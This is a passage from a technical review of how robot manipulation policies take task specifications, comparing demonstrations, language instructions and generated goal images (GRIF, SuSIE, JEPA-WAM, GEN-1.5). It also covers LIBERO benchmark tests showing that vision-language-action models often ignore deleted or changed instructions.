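In *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?* (2022), Yuchen Cui and colleagues explored easier ways to specify a goal. Their method, ZeST, used pictures from the internet, hand-drawn sketches and words. A user can provide a sketch or a picture of somebody else's kitchen without doing the task first. According to *Using Both Demonstrations and Language Instructions to Efficiently Learn Robotic Tasks*, ZeST showed that pretrained vision-language models contain useful information for selecting a robot's goal. But ZeST's policies did not take the task directly as an input.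 Recognising which outcome matches a sketch is a different ability from acting on the sketch, so a comparison that tests only recognition cannot replace one that tests action.

### Whether two forms are better than one

Combining an instruction with a demonstration gave the best score in every row of the DeL-TaCo table. The tasks were designed so that each would be ambiguous on its own. If the demonstration shows the arm putting a cup in a red container at the front left, the user might have meant the red container, the front one or the left one. Once the containers change places, only the instruction can show which was meant. The instruction may use a word for an object that is new to the policy, but the demonstration shows which object the word refers to.

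To estimate how many demonstrations the instruction could replace, the experimenters further trained the policy that received only demonstrations on the test tasks. Its success rate rose from 20.8% to 23.4% with 10 extra demonstrations per task, 24.6% with 25, 26.1% with 50 and 32.9% with 100. DeL-TaCo reached 25.8% with one demonstration and one sentence. The experimenters concluded that adding the sentence helped as much as about 50 extra demonstrations per task, or roughly 5,000 in all.

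That figure is approximate, because the scores vary by two to three points between training runs, so 25 demonstrations may have been nearly as good as 50. The figure would also change with the ambiguity of the demonstrations. In another version of the test, the scene contained two identical copies of the target object, and the instruction did not say which one to take. Adding the instruction to the demonstration then raised the score by three points rather than five, from 27.5% to 30.5%. If a demonstration already specifies the task completely, adding an instruction might not help at all.

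In MUTEX's simulated experiments, adding language to an image or video did not improve the score. A written goal with a goal image scored 59.2%, against 61.6% for the image alone. Spoken instructions with a video scored 59.6%, against 63.2% for the video alone, and all six forms together scored 60.1%. Shah and colleagues suspect that the policy had already learned the information shared across the forms, and that interpreting several specifications at once was harder. Another possibility is that the images and videos already identified the task, so the words added no information. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, but the last would also account for the gains in DeL-TaCo, where the demonstrations were deliberately ambiguous.

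MUTEX benefited from training on several forms of specification, even though each trial supplied only one. On average it beat separate policies for each form by 10.3 points in simulation and 14.3 on the real robot. In the first stage of training, the network learned to predict hidden parts of one specification with the help of the others. The second stage pulled the encodings of the other five forms towards that of the video. Consistent with this, written instructions gained 13.1 points in simulation, while video, the target, gained 1.2.

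Training on both instructions and demonstrations is not enough on its own, though. The DeL-TaCo experiments included a version of Lynch and Sermanet's method, in which separate encoders share a policy but nothing directly aligns their outputs. It scored 7.5% on the new tasks, compared with 17.1% for a policy trained on instructions alone. DeL-TaCo's own score fell from 25.8% to 10.0% without the part of its training that links each demonstration to its instruction.

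### A few seconds of demonstration as a prompt

In August 2026 the company Generalist AI announced GEN-1.5, a model that attempts a task after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. The user loads a recording of the task, made with a pair of handheld grippers or by the robot itself, into the model's 30-second memory. The rest of the memory holds the robot's current observations. The model then attempts the task without any change to its weights.

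A prompt gave a usable first attempt very quickly, with an average success rate of 59% over ten short tasks that included handling zippers, opening jars and taking money out of a wallet. Ten further training steps on five minutes of recordings per task, or about 50 demonstrations, raised the average to 83%. One training step on one minute of recordings gave 66.5% on a task held out from the model's earlier training.

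Generalist AI ran these tests itself. It reports standard deviations of about ten points but not the number of trials, so it is hard to judge how precise the averages are. The company describes the tasks as simple and the success rates as modest, and it says that skills learned from a prompt are more brittle than those learned through further training. According to Xataka's *Hasta ahora había que entrenar a un robot para cada tarea nueva*, WIRED journalists who watched the robots also remarked on their inconsistency. Ted Xiao, a researcher who worked on Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, was more enthusiastic, and his opinion carries some weight, although it is not an independent measurement. Li Yuan (2026) reports in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* that Xiao considers GEN-1.5 the best result so far in learning a task from one demonstration, and that it reminded him of using GPT-3 for the first time.

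It is also unclear how new the ten tasks were to the model. Generalist AI did not deliberately put them into the training data, but it chose them without regard to what the data contained. Similar movements may well appear somewhere in the data, which cover activities in homes, warehouses and factories and, according to Xataka, total more than half a million hours. Li Yuan points out that a few seconds of demonstration can show a robot what to do now but cannot teach it from scratch how to grasp and control objects. Generalist AI similarly compares prompting to reminding the model of something it nearly knows.

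Some of Generalist AI's examples weaken the practical case for language. Users can combine demonstrations for GEN-1.5 much as they combine words in an instruction. Given separate recordings of unzipping a pouch and taking money out of it, the robot did one after the other and supplied the connecting movements itself. A recording from a simulator can also prompt a real robot, even though the model's training included no simulated data. The robot can therefore attempt some tasks without anyone first performing them physically. These are selected examples, and the company gives no success rates for them.

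GEN-1.5 also accepts words as an input, but Generalist AI does not report how often it completes the same ten tasks when given a sentence instead of a demonstration. The company argues that actions such as pressing two Lego bricks together are far easier to show than to describe. That is plausible, but the 59% score for demonstrations cannot support it without a score for sentences. Even a direct comparison on this model would probably favour demonstrations, because they are recordings of physical work, which is mainly what the model learned from. A vision-language-action model might do better with sentences, because it starts from web text and images.

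## Linking instructions to goal images

Hindsight relabelling makes it easy to train robots with goal images, but most users would rather type a sentence than photograph the finished task. A system could offer both advantages by translating the sentence into a form that a goal-image policy accepts. GRIF (Myers et al., 2023) does this with an encoder that maps a sentence to nearly the same vector as the matching images, so nobody has to produce a goal image. Other systems use an image generator to create one from the sentence.

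GRIF appeared at about the same time as RT-2, and its experiments compare it only with small policies trained on the same recordings, not with any vision-language-action model. It is still useful to study closely because the paper reports results for every task and for versions of the system with one part removed.

### Two encoders and a shared policy

GRIF consists of three networks. A language encoder f turns the instruction ℓ into a list of numbers, z. A goal encoder h turns two pictures of the scene, one from the start (s₀) and one from the end (g), into a list of the same length. The policy π(a | s, z) receives the current camera image s and z, but its input doesn't indicate which encoder produced z.

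1. The 7,000 labelled recordings train the two encoders, so that an instruction and the recording it describes produce similar values of z.
2. Both encoders are then frozen, which means that their weights no longer change.
3. Behavioural cloning trains the policy on all 54,000 recordings. A labelled recording can supply z through either encoder, but the 47,000 unlabelled ones can supply it only through the goal encoder. Their goal is the final frame half the time and a randomly chosen earlier frame the other half.
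4. When a user types an instruction, f computes z and the policy acts on it.

The last step works only if f(ℓ) is close to h(s₀, g) for a goal picture g that nobody has taken. The policy can then apply everything it learned from the unlabelled recordings. If f(ℓ) is closer to h's output for a different task, the robot may competently carry out the wrong task.

Lynch and Sermanet did not explicitly train the encoders to agree, so their policy could learn to rely on details that appear in images but are missing from a user's sentence. Myers and colleagues added a separate training objective for this agreement.

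### Matching an instruction to a change

Myers and colleagues match an instruction to the change from start to goal, because an instruction such as "move the metal pan to the left" describes what should change and leaves out the rest of the scene. Matching the instruction to the goal image alone would be the more obvious design, since CLIP learned to match a caption to a single picture.

Suppose a recording ends with the towel next to the microwave and the pan on the hob. The robot may have moved only the towel or only the pan. If the encoder received only the goal image, it would have to match the same picture to "put the towel next to the microwave" in one recording and "put the pan on the hob" in another. Adding the start image removes the ambiguity by showing which object moved. It also gives the encoder less to learn, since it can usually ignore whatever looks the same in both images.

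The start image costs nothing extra, because every recording has a first frame. A user who gives an instruction does not supply either picture.

### The contrastive loss

The encoders learn from a contrastive loss called InfoNCE, which rewards similarity between things that belong together and penalises it between things that do not. The similarity here is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers,

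C(s₀, g, ℓ) = cos(f(ℓ), h(s₀, g))

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. For one labelled recording (s⁺, g⁺, ℓ⁺) and k other recordings that serve as negatives, the loss has two halves:

L_lang→goal = − log [ exp(C(s⁺, g⁺, ℓ⁺)/τ) / ( exp(C(s⁺, g⁺, ℓ⁺)/τ) + Σᵢ exp(C(sᵢ⁻, gᵢ⁻, ℓ⁺)/τ) ) ]

L_goal→lang = − log [ exp(C(s⁺, g⁺, ℓ⁺)/τ) / ( exp(C(s⁺, g⁺, ℓ⁺)/τ) + Σᵢ exp(C(s⁺, g⁺, ℓᵢ⁻)/τ) ) ]

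The total is the sum of two terms. The fraction in each term is the probability of choosing the right match from k + 1 candidates. In one term, the match is a recording for a given instruction, and in the other it is an instruction for a given recording. The temperature τ controls how strongly a difference in similarity affects that probability.

An invented batch of three recordings from one kitchen shows how this works. The table gives the similarities partway through training.

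| Instruction | Recording 1: towel moved next to the microwave | Recording 2: towel moved in front of the microwave | Recording 3: pan moved onto the hob |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Put the towel next to the microwave" | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| "Put the towel in front of the microwave" | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| "Put the pan on the hob" | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

With τ = 0.2, the top row becomes exp(4) = 54.6, exp(3) = 20.1 and exp(0.5) = 1.6. The probability of choosing the correct recording is 54.6 / 76.3 = 0.715, and the loss is −log 0.715 = 0.335. For the other half of the loss, the first column gives a probability of 54.6 / (54.6 + 7.4 + 2.7) = 0.844 and a loss of 0.170. The total for this instruction and its recording is 0.505.

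Training adjusts the weights to raise the 0.8 and lower the other entries in its row and column. It moves the instruction away from each wrong recording in proportion to that recording's probability, so the push away from recording 2 is about twelve times as strong as the push away from recording 3. Most of the learning therefore goes into distinguishing "next to" from "in front of", which is the distinction needed in this kitchen.

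### Why the negatives must share a scene

The encoders no longer learn this if the other two recordings come from different kitchens. Their similarities to the instruction might be 0.1 and 0.0, because they show different objects. The probability of the correct match is then 54.6 / (54.6 + 1.6 + 1.0) = 0.954, and the loss is only 0.047. The encoders can achieve this just by recognising the kitchen, without getting any better at distinguishing the two towel tasks.

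Myers and colleagues report that when they drew negatives at random from the whole dataset, the encoders often matched instructions to pictures of the right scene, regardless of the task. This is useless to a robot that is already in the scene and has to choose among the tasks possible there.

Their remedy was to draw half of each batch of 256 recordings in random order and the other half in storage order, which keeps recordings from the same scene together. A drawback is that a batch can contain two recordings of the same task, and the loss then pushes an instruction away from a recording it describes correctly.

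### Giving CLIP two pictures

Seven thousand labelled recordings are too few to teach an encoder what every kitchen object looks like, so GRIF starts from CLIP. CLIP's image encoder accepts one picture, while the goal encoder needs two. Myers and colleagues stacked the start and goal images and altered only the first layer, whose weights are W. They made two copies of W and halved the values in each:

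W′ = [W/2 ; W/2]

so that the layer's output is ½(W s₀ + W g).

Because the layer only multiplies and adds, its output for the two pictures equals the original layer's output for their average. If a pixel has the value 0.2 at the start and 0.8 at the end, and its original weight is 3, the new layer uses the halved weight to compute 1.5 × 0.2 + 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.5, which equals 3 × 0.5. If the weights were not halved, the output would be twice as large, and the later layers would receive values outside the range they were trained on.

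At this point CLIP processes something like a double exposure of the start and goal images, with the towel faintly visible in both places. Swapping the two images would give the same output, so the encoder cannot yet distinguish moving the towel to the microwave from moving it away. Further training on the labelled recordings lets the two halves of W′ diverge. Myers and colleagues describe the altered network as a capable starting point and do not claim the alteration is enough on its own.

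### The test on a real robot

The robot was a small six-joint arm in a toy kitchen. It had an over-the-shoulder camera and received five movement commands per second. Its training recordings came from 24 environments with about 100 objects. The test had fifteen instructions in three scenes. Scene A held a knife, a pepper, a towel and a pot, and the project's web page, *goal instructions*, describes this scene as new. Scene B held a mushroom, a towel, a spoon and a pot, and scene C held only a towel. Each policy had ten trials per instruction in scenes A and B and five per instruction in scene C, for a total of 130.

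Myers and colleagues compared GRIF with four alternatives. One cloned only the labelled recordings. Another, LLfP, followed Lynch and Sermanet's method. A version of BC-Z added a term that pulls matching pairs together but does not push other pairs apart. The last represented goals with R3M, a frozen image encoder designed for robot manipulation. These are the mean success rates over tasks, calculated from the paper's results for each task:

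| Policy | Scene A (8 tasks) | Scene B (3 tasks) | Scene C (4 tasks) | All 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIF | 74% | 87% | 90% | 81% |
| BC-Z version | 34% | 33% | 75% | 45% |
| LLfP | 19% | 27% | 55% | 30% |
| R3M version | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cloning, labelled data only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Ten trials are too few to rank policies on a single task. For example, the BC-Z version beat GRIF by one trial at putting the pan on the towel, a difference that could easily be chance. GRIF's lead across all the tasks combined is much larger than chance would explain.

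Scene C was the easiest because the towel was the only object the robot was asked to move. For "move the towel to the left" and "move the towel to the front", the judge accepted any noticeable movement in the right direction, so a diagonal push could satisfy both. GRIF, LLfP and the BC-Z version all scored 100% on these two instructions. On "move the towel next to the cans", which requires a particular destination, they scored 60%, 0% and 20% respectively.

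### How many of the instructions were new

The paper calls all fifteen instructions unseen, but in an October 2023 blog post, Myers and colleagues say that some are well represented in the training data and others are novel and require compositional generalisation. In the abstract in the conference proceedings, published the following month, they report generalisation to instructions "outside of the labeled data". This fits both accounts because it does not specify how many of the tested instructions were outside that data.

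A detail in the paper's appendix supports the blog post. To vary the wording, Myers and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write five paraphrases of each instruction in the dataset. Their example of the request uses the instruction "put the mushroom in the metal pot", which is also a test instruction in scene B. If the example came from the dataset, at least one test instruction appeared word for word in the training data.

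However, the well-represented instructions were probably not the most common ones. Cloning on the labelled data failed at all fifteen tasks, although according to the paper it succeeds at tasks that the training data cover heavily.

The comparison between policies is still fair, because they all trained on the same dataset or its labelled part and used the same paraphrases. But 81% can't be taken as the success rate on held-out instructions, because some of the fifteen may not have been held out.

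### What each part of GRIF contributed

Myers and colleagues repeated the scene A tasks, removing or changing one part of GRIF each time. The averages below again come from the results for each task.

| Version of GRIF | Mean success in scene A |
|---|---|
| Complete | 74% |
| Encoders not frozen before policy training | 71% |
| No unlabelled recordings | 48% |
| No start image | 41% |
| No contrastive loss | 41% |
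| No CLIP | 8% |

In this scene, GRIF succeeded in 48% of its trials with only the 7,000 labelled recordings, which contradicts the paper's statement that a policy must use unlabelled recordings to have any success with new instructions. Ordinary cloning scored zero with the same labelled recordings, so GRIF's encoders and training method account for those 48 points, and the 47,000 unlabelled recordings account for another 26. According to the paper, GRIF without the unlabelled recordings was mostly worse at manipulation, not at understanding the instruction. This makes sense because the labelled recordings had already taught the encoders to connect words with changes in the scene.

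The result for the start image is harder to interpret. According to the text, the version without it "fails almost completely", but in the appendix that version scores between 10% and 70% on every task. The description fits the version without CLIP, which scored between 0% and 30%. The appendix may have the headings of these two columns swapped. Swapping them back would make the numbers match the text, which describes only a large drop from removing CLIP. It would also explain why, in the printed results, GRIF without CLIP does much worse in scene A than the BC-Z version, even though the BC-Z version also lacked CLIP and had a simpler form of alignment.

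The later blog post does not show which score is correct. It reports only that matching language to changes led to significant improvements over the standard CLIP-style objective, which would be true of either score. The start image helped in both cases, but leaving it out may have lowered performance by about 33 points or about 66, and the same uncertainty applies to CLIP.

### Understanding the task and carrying it out

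The other policies scored low because of two kinds of failure. In a grounding failure, the robot reaches for the wrong object, puts the right one in the wrong place, or does nothing useful. Myers and colleagues also saw policies finish the right task and then start another, since the instruction no longer fitted the scene. In a manipulation failure, the robot attempts the right task but misses its grasp, moves imprecisely or lets go at the wrong moment.

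Cloning on the labelled recordings failed mainly at manipulation. LLfP, which also trained on the unlabelled ones, manipulated objects much better and followed common instructions, but it could not ground more complex ones. The BC-Z version also manipulated objects better but still struggled with new instructions. This pattern supports GRIF's idea that a robot can learn physical skills from unlabelled recordings and the meaning of words from elsewhere. The evidence would be stronger if Myers and colleagues had counted each kind of failure, as Shah and colleagues did for MUTEX, rather than only giving examples.

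They did measure grounding without moving the robot. Given an instruction from a held-out recording, the encoders had to place the matching pair of start and goal images among the five most similar in a batch of 256. Myers and colleagues varied the number of labels used in training:

| Labelled recordings | Correct pair among the top five |
|---|---|
| 7,000 | 86% |
| 5,000 | 81% |
| 3,000 | 73% |
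| 1,000 | 52% |

Recognising the scene may account for much of the 52% success rate, even though random guessing would succeed only about 2% of the time. If a batch were spread evenly over the 24 environments, each would contribute about eleven recordings, and an encoder that recognised only the environment would succeed 47% of the time. The rise from 52% to 86% is therefore better evidence of learning about tasks than the 52% is. A test with all 256 recordings from one scene would measure grounding more directly.

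### Drawing the goal

A person may be able to see an error in a goal picture before the robot moves, which is an advantage over GRIF's list of numbers. *DALL-E-Bot* (2022) used the image generator DALL-E 2, without further training, to produce goal images for rearranging objects, so that users would not have to supply them.

In October 2023, Kevin Black and colleagues introduced SuSIE, which applied this approach in steps. They took a model that edits photographs on request and trained it further on captioned videos of people and robots. Given the current camera image and the instruction, the model generated a subgoal image showing how the scene should look after the next step. A separate policy moved the arm to match that image, and the model then generated the next one. The newer policy π0.7 also uses subgoal images.

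SuSIE's policy never received the instruction, so it could not ignore the words and repeat a movement it had learned for the scene. But this only moved the grounding problem to the image model. If the model generated an image of the spoon on the towel when the user had asked for the knife, even a perfect policy would put the spoon on the towel.

The goal image also has to be physically possible. *Generative Image as Action Models* (2024) argues that generators often cannot predict the exact pixels of interactions with deformable objects, such as a crumpled towel, or with loose grains. Another approach, used in *GR-MG* (2024), is to give the policy both the instruction and the goal image. GR-MG was designed to learn from partly labelled data, including robot recordings without text and videos of people without robot actions.

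### Pictures that do not show the robot's own scene

The policy in *JEPA-WAM* treats the generated image as an illustration of the task, so the image doesn't need to be exact. The policy builds on Fast-WAM, a world action model (a robot policy that learns to predict future video together with actions). A small image generator receives the instruction inside a fixed prompt for a picture of a robot at the moment it completes the task. The generator does not receive the camera image, so the table, objects and viewpoint in its picture can differ from the real ones.

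During preparation, the generator draws 1,024 pictures for each training instruction, using different random seeds. One is chosen at random for each training step. A frozen encoder, V-JEPA 2.1, turns the picture into features that depend less on its exact pixels, and the policy receives these features alongside the instruction. At run time, the generator draws one picture when the instruction arrives, and the policy uses that picture until the instruction changes.

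The experiments used eleven tasks on a real robot, including handing over an egg and putting the same egg on a plate, so the scene alone did not determine the task. The training data consisted of 1,370 demonstrations. Each policy had ten trials per task in each of three conditions, and the person judging the trials did not know which policy was running.

| Condition | π0 | Fast-WAM | JEPA-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|
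| Familiar scenes and instructions | 30.0% | 77.3% | 87.3% |
| Additional objects in the scene | 7.3% | 47.3% | 74.5% |
| Reworded instructions | 23.6% | 66.4% | 80.9% |

Fast-WAM is the more informative comparison, because it started from the same pretrained weights and trained on the same demonstrations, but without pictures. JEPA-WAM's largest gain over Fast-WAM came with additional objects, where the instructions were familiar. In the toy-sorting task, for instance, the robot had to put food on a plate and everything else in a box, with kinds of object that had not appeared in the sorting demonstrations. JEPA-WAM succeeded in eight of ten trials and Fast-WAM in one. The gain on reworded instructions was smaller, about 14 points, and those instructions described trained tasks rather than new ones.

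Another experiment varied the number and source of the pictures on eight of the tasks. Fast-WAM's average on the same eight, which can be calculated from the published results for each task, gives a baseline without pictures. Every score comes from 80 trials and has a standard error of about five points.

| Pictures per instruction | Familiar | Additional objects | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Fast-WAM) | 73.8% | 45.0% | 60.0% |
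| 64 frames from real demonstrations | 68.8% | 47.5% | 53.8% |
| 64 generated | 73.8% | 61.2% | 58.8% |
| 512 generated | 75.0% | 62.5% | 70.0% |
| 1,024 generated | 82.5% | 67.5% | 75.0% |

With 64 generated pictures, the policy did no better than Fast-WAM on familiar or reworded instructions. It needed hundreds of pictures to do better on reworded ones. Frames from real demonstrations did not help, although they showed the correct table from the correct camera. The paper suggests that generated pictures show the relevant objects more prominently and that their variety makes the policy less dependent on the look of the training workspace.

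The method needs hundreds of pictures, which favours the explanation based on variety. The robot cannot learn where the egg is from a picture of some other table, but many different pictures of one task can stop the policy from associating that task with a single sentence and a single background. Many paraphrases of each instruction might have a similar effect with less work. The experiments did not test this, so they cannot show that the added variety has to be visual.

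### Predicting the goal and the action with one model

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Dynin-Robotics*, combined the picture generator and the policy in one network. The network divides text, images and robot actions into tokens, and it learns by filling in tokens that are hidden during training. When the hidden tokens are actions, it serves as a policy. It can also predict the next camera view after an action, predict the finished scene from an instruction, or write an instruction that fits a recording. Hindsight relabelling lacks this last step for language, but Ralls, in *Picturing the outcome may help robots follow instructions*, reports that the team judged the written instructions only by eye.

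To act on an instruction ℓ, the network can first draw the goal from the initial view x₀ and then choose actions with that picture as an extra input:

x_g ~ p(x_g | x₀, ℓ)

a ~ p(a | x_t, ℓ, x_g)

The network can also predict the action and the next view together, so that each prediction influences the other while both are incomplete. In a third method, the network generates small variations of an action and scores each by how probable it makes a reference image, such as the predicted goal. A variation replaces the original action only if it improves the score by a set margin and is not too improbable under the policy itself.

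Lee and colleagues pretrained the model on about 1.33 million robot recordings, then adapted it to each test setting. They tested its response to indirect instructions on two simulated tasks, selecting a fruit and putting a flower in a vase. According to Ralls, "Insert the rose into the vase" became a request to handle "the flower linked to gestures of love" and arrange it in the vase. The model did better on such instructions when trained on all four kinds of prediction than when adapted to predict actions alone.

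Ralls reports that the model did worse with only the goal picture, or only the prediction of the next view, than with neither, but improved when it used both. Yet Lee and colleagues describe the method that uses only the goal picture as the default. The goal picture alone may have hurt performance because an incorrect picture can mislead a policy that would otherwise have followed the instruction. A better result from a system that predicts goals can be credited to the goal pictures only if the same system has also been tested without them.

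On a real arm, Dynin-Robotics averaged 78.4% over four kinds of task, compared with 76.9% for π0.5 and 73.6% for Cosmos Policy, which builds on a video generator. Ralls notes that Cosmos Policy was the best at three of the four. Dynin-Robotics led only when the instruction specified the order in which to stack coloured cubes, with 68.5% against 64.0% for π0.5 and 42.0% for Cosmos Policy. Better use of language should help most on that kind of task, but the systems differ in much more than whether they draw a goal, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

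The accuracy of the pictures is also uncertain. Copying the previous frame still scores better than the model's prediction on standard measures of similarity to the real next frame. A copy omits the object's movement, but it scores well because most of a kitchen looks the same from one moment to the next. Lee's team argues that scores for the whole image don't capture these small changes, and leaves a direct test of them to future work.

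## Tests that remove or change the instruction

A policy can succeed without using its instruction if the scene alone shows which task to do. The simplest check is to delete the instruction, leave the scene unchanged, and see whether the robot behaves differently. If it still moves the towel next to the microwave, the instruction did not determine its choice. Researchers can also swap the instruction for a counterfactual one, which asks for a different but feasible task in the same scene, such as "put the towel in the sink".

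### LIBERO and its four suites

Many of these tests use a simulated benchmark called LIBERO. *LIBERO* (2023) presented 130 tasks for studying how a robot carries knowledge over from one task to the next, and developers of vision-language-action models now mostly report results on four suites of ten tasks:

- LIBERO-Spatial asks the robot to pick up a black bowl. According to *AxisGuide* (2026), the scene often contains a second, identical bowl, so only the position distinguishes them.
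- LIBERO-Object asks for a different object in each task, such as a can of alphabet soup.
- LIBERO-Goal keeps the same objects in the same layout and changes only what the robot should do with them.
- LIBERO-Long, also called LIBERO-10, contains longer tasks.

Developers usually train a pretrained model further (fine-tune it) on demonstrations of these 40 tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) object in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test then repeats the training tasks, with the same sentences and objects and only slightly different starting positions. Many models now score above 95%. A policy could do this without using the instruction in Spatial, Object and Long, where each scene goes with a single task, but not in Goal, where ten tasks begin from the same scene.

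### Deleting the instruction

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, ran three fine-tuned models on LIBERO with and without instructions. OpenVLA-OFT has seven billion parameters and π0 has three billion, while π0.5 is a successor to π0 with broader pretraining. These are the success rates, in per cent:

| Policy | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
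|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Given | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 | 97.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Deleted | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 | 69.1 |
| π0 | Given | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 | 94.2 |
| π0 | Deleted | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 | 18.5 |
| π0.5 | Given | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
| π0.5 | Deleted | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 | 51.7 |

OpenVLA-OFT's score barely dropped on Object, where the scene identifies the task. On Goal, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 both fell to about 10%, the score a policy would get by always performing the same one of the ten tasks.

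With the instructions restored, all three policies completed at least 95% of the Goal trials, so they can use words to choose among tasks. OpenVLA-OFT used the same weights for Goal as for Object, where it hardly needed an instruction. This would be expected if a policy learns to use words only where the training data make them necessary. However, the Goal score shows only that the policy can tell ten familiar sentences apart, and ten task numbers would have worked equally well.

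π0's average fell from 94.2% to 18.5% when the instruction was empty. This may not mean that π0 depends on language most, because an empty instruction is unusual input. A policy that has always received a sentence may move badly without one, even if it can identify the task from the images.

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training a policy without instructions. It scored 90.2% on Spatial, 99.6% on Object and 86.0% on Long, compared with 97.8%, 98.8% and 92.0% for the same model trained with instructions. On Goal it scored 9.8%, compared with 97.4%. The pictures in the first three suites therefore contain nearly all the information a policy needs, so missing information alone cannot explain π0's low scores there. But this experiment measures how predictable the tasks are from the scenes, and a policy trained with instructions may have learned to use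 them even where it didn't have to.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a result in *LIBERO-Plus* that does not fit this pattern. They also deleted OpenVLA-OFT's instructions, and performance changed little on Object but dropped significantly only on Long. They suggest that longer tasks need more guidance from language. Fang's and Lian's teams instead found that performance changed little on Long and fell sharply on Goal. This second pattern is more plausible, because the ten Goal tasks share a scene, so only the instruction identifies which one to do.

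Zhou and colleagues replaced "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with strings such as "xxx", and the arm followed almost the same path. When they removed the bottle, the arm still followed that path and closed its gripper on nothing. When they put alphabet soup in the bottle's place, it picked up the soup. These examples have no success counts, but they suggest that the policy also made little use of the image. It seems to have recognised the general scene and repeated a memorised movement.

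### Two more experiments without instructions

In another pilot experiment, Lian and colleagues trained a policy without instructions and tested it on 24 simulated tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark. Its average success rate was 44.6%, compared with 47.8% for a policy trained with instructions. The training and test scenes were so similar that the task could be predicted from the look of the scene. Since instructions raised the success rate by only 3.2 percentage points, most of the failures had some cause other than a missing instruction.

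The other experiment used recordings of real robots from the BridgeDataV2 and Fractal datasets. The policy's training loss (its error in predicting the recorded actions) was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. Lian and colleagues call these values comparable and conclude that the policy can find visual shortcuts even in varied data. But the loss averages over every moment of a recording. Once the arm is halfway to a spoon, the picture shows where it is going, so a policy can predict most of the movement even if it could not identify the task at the start.

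The policy then succeeded in close to 0% of trials in SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look different from the recordings. This shows that whatever visual cues it had learned did not carry over to new scenes, but it is not evidence that ordinary policies ignore their instructions. The corresponding model trained with instructions scored 55.2% in the same simulator, so instructions seem to have made a large difference there.

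### Rewording the instruction

Fei and colleagues built LIBERO-Plus by changing LIBERO's tasks in seven ways: the camera position, the arm's starting pose, the lighting, the background, the image quality, the arrangement of objects and the wording of the instruction. They discarded variants that were too easy and kept 10,030. They used a language model to reword the instructions. Some rewordings add irrelevant context, and others replace a name with a description, so that a plate becomes "the flat surface used for holding food".

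In Fei and colleagues' initial tests of ten models, rewording the instruction lowered success by 25.3 percentage points on average, less than any other change except a new background. OpenVLA-OFT fell only from 97.1% to 81.5%. Fei and colleagues considered three explanations: the model understood varied language, relied on a few keywords, or made little use of the instruction. They thought reliance on keywords was unlikely because the model still performed well when the rewording replaced them. Its score on Object with a blank instruction then suggested that it made little use of the instruction, rather than that it understood varied language.

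An older model, OpenVLA, lost 49.7 points when its instructions were reworded. A policy that ignored the words would have lost nothing, so the instructions clearly affected OpenVLA's movements. But an unfamiliar sentence can disturb a policy without directing it to the right task, so neither a drop after rewording nor the absence of one is evidence of understanding.

Newer models perform better on reworded instructions. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 91.2% on the reworded instructions in LIBERO-Plus and 87.8% overall, 2.1 points above π0.5. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 83.9% on reworded instructions and 80.0% overall for another model, but cautions that its results do not demonstrate understanding of all language variations. This caution is justified, because a reworded instruction still calls for the same movement. *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) tested a policy on the LIBERO-PRO benchmark and reports that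 it scored 93.0% when only the wording changed and 21.5% when the task changed.

### Asking for a different task in the same scene

Fei and colleagues changed the task itself by asking for a different object already in the LIBERO-Object scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. The success rate fell almost to zero. In nearly all the recordings they examined, the robot picked up the original object.

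Fang and colleagues turned this kind of test into a benchmark called LIBERO-CF, which gives new, feasible instructions in LIBERO's scenes. CF-Spatial has 15 tasks that involve objects previously in the background, CF-Object has 10 that ask for a different object, and CF-Long has 10 longer tasks with new targets. CF-OOD has 15 tasks with objects that were absent from the fine-tuning data. They ran each policy 50 times on each task.

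The benchmark has two measures. A trial counts towards the grounding rate if the gripper touches the object named in the instruction, and towards the success rate only if the robot completes the task. Fang and colleagues also counted how often the robot completed the old task from that scene instead. The averages over the four suites, in per cent, were:

| Policy | Touched the named object | Completed the new task | Completed the old task |
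|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 60.9 |
| X-VLA | 37.3 | 13.8 | 39.3 |

A policy that scores low with a blank instruction may still fail to follow a new one, as π0 often did. On the original Object suite, π0 performed the trained task in only 26.8% of trials without an instruction. On CF-Object, it performed the old task in 45.0% of trials, even though the instruction was for a different task. The difference was larger on the long tasks (15.6% without an instruction and 63.1% with a different one), but on Spatial the rate was higher without an instruction.

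π0.5 touched the named object in 30.8% of trials but finished the new task in only 13.2%. In the remaining 17.6% it reached the right object and then failed, perhaps because it fumbled the grasp or took the object to the wrong place.

Fang and colleagues then removed the object of the old task from each CF-Spatial scene and repeated the same instructions. Average success over the first three policies doubled, from 20.0% to 40.0%, and for π0.5 it rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Many of the earlier failures therefore happened because the old object drew the arm away, not because the policy couldn't make the new movement. However, some of the gain may come from having fewer objects to choose from rather than from better use of the words.

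### Which part of the instruction fails

Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, wrote 59 new tasks for unchanged LIBERO scenes and checked that each was physically possible. π0.5 completed 93.8% of trials on the 40 original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones, with 20 trials per task. Sorting the new tasks by what changed gave these results:

| What the new instruction changes | Tasks | Successful trials | Success |
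|---|---|---|---|
| The object to move | 38 | 223 of 760 | 29.3% |
| The destination | 13 | 0 of 260 | 0% |
| Which of two identical objects to move | 5 | 11 of 100 | 11.0% |
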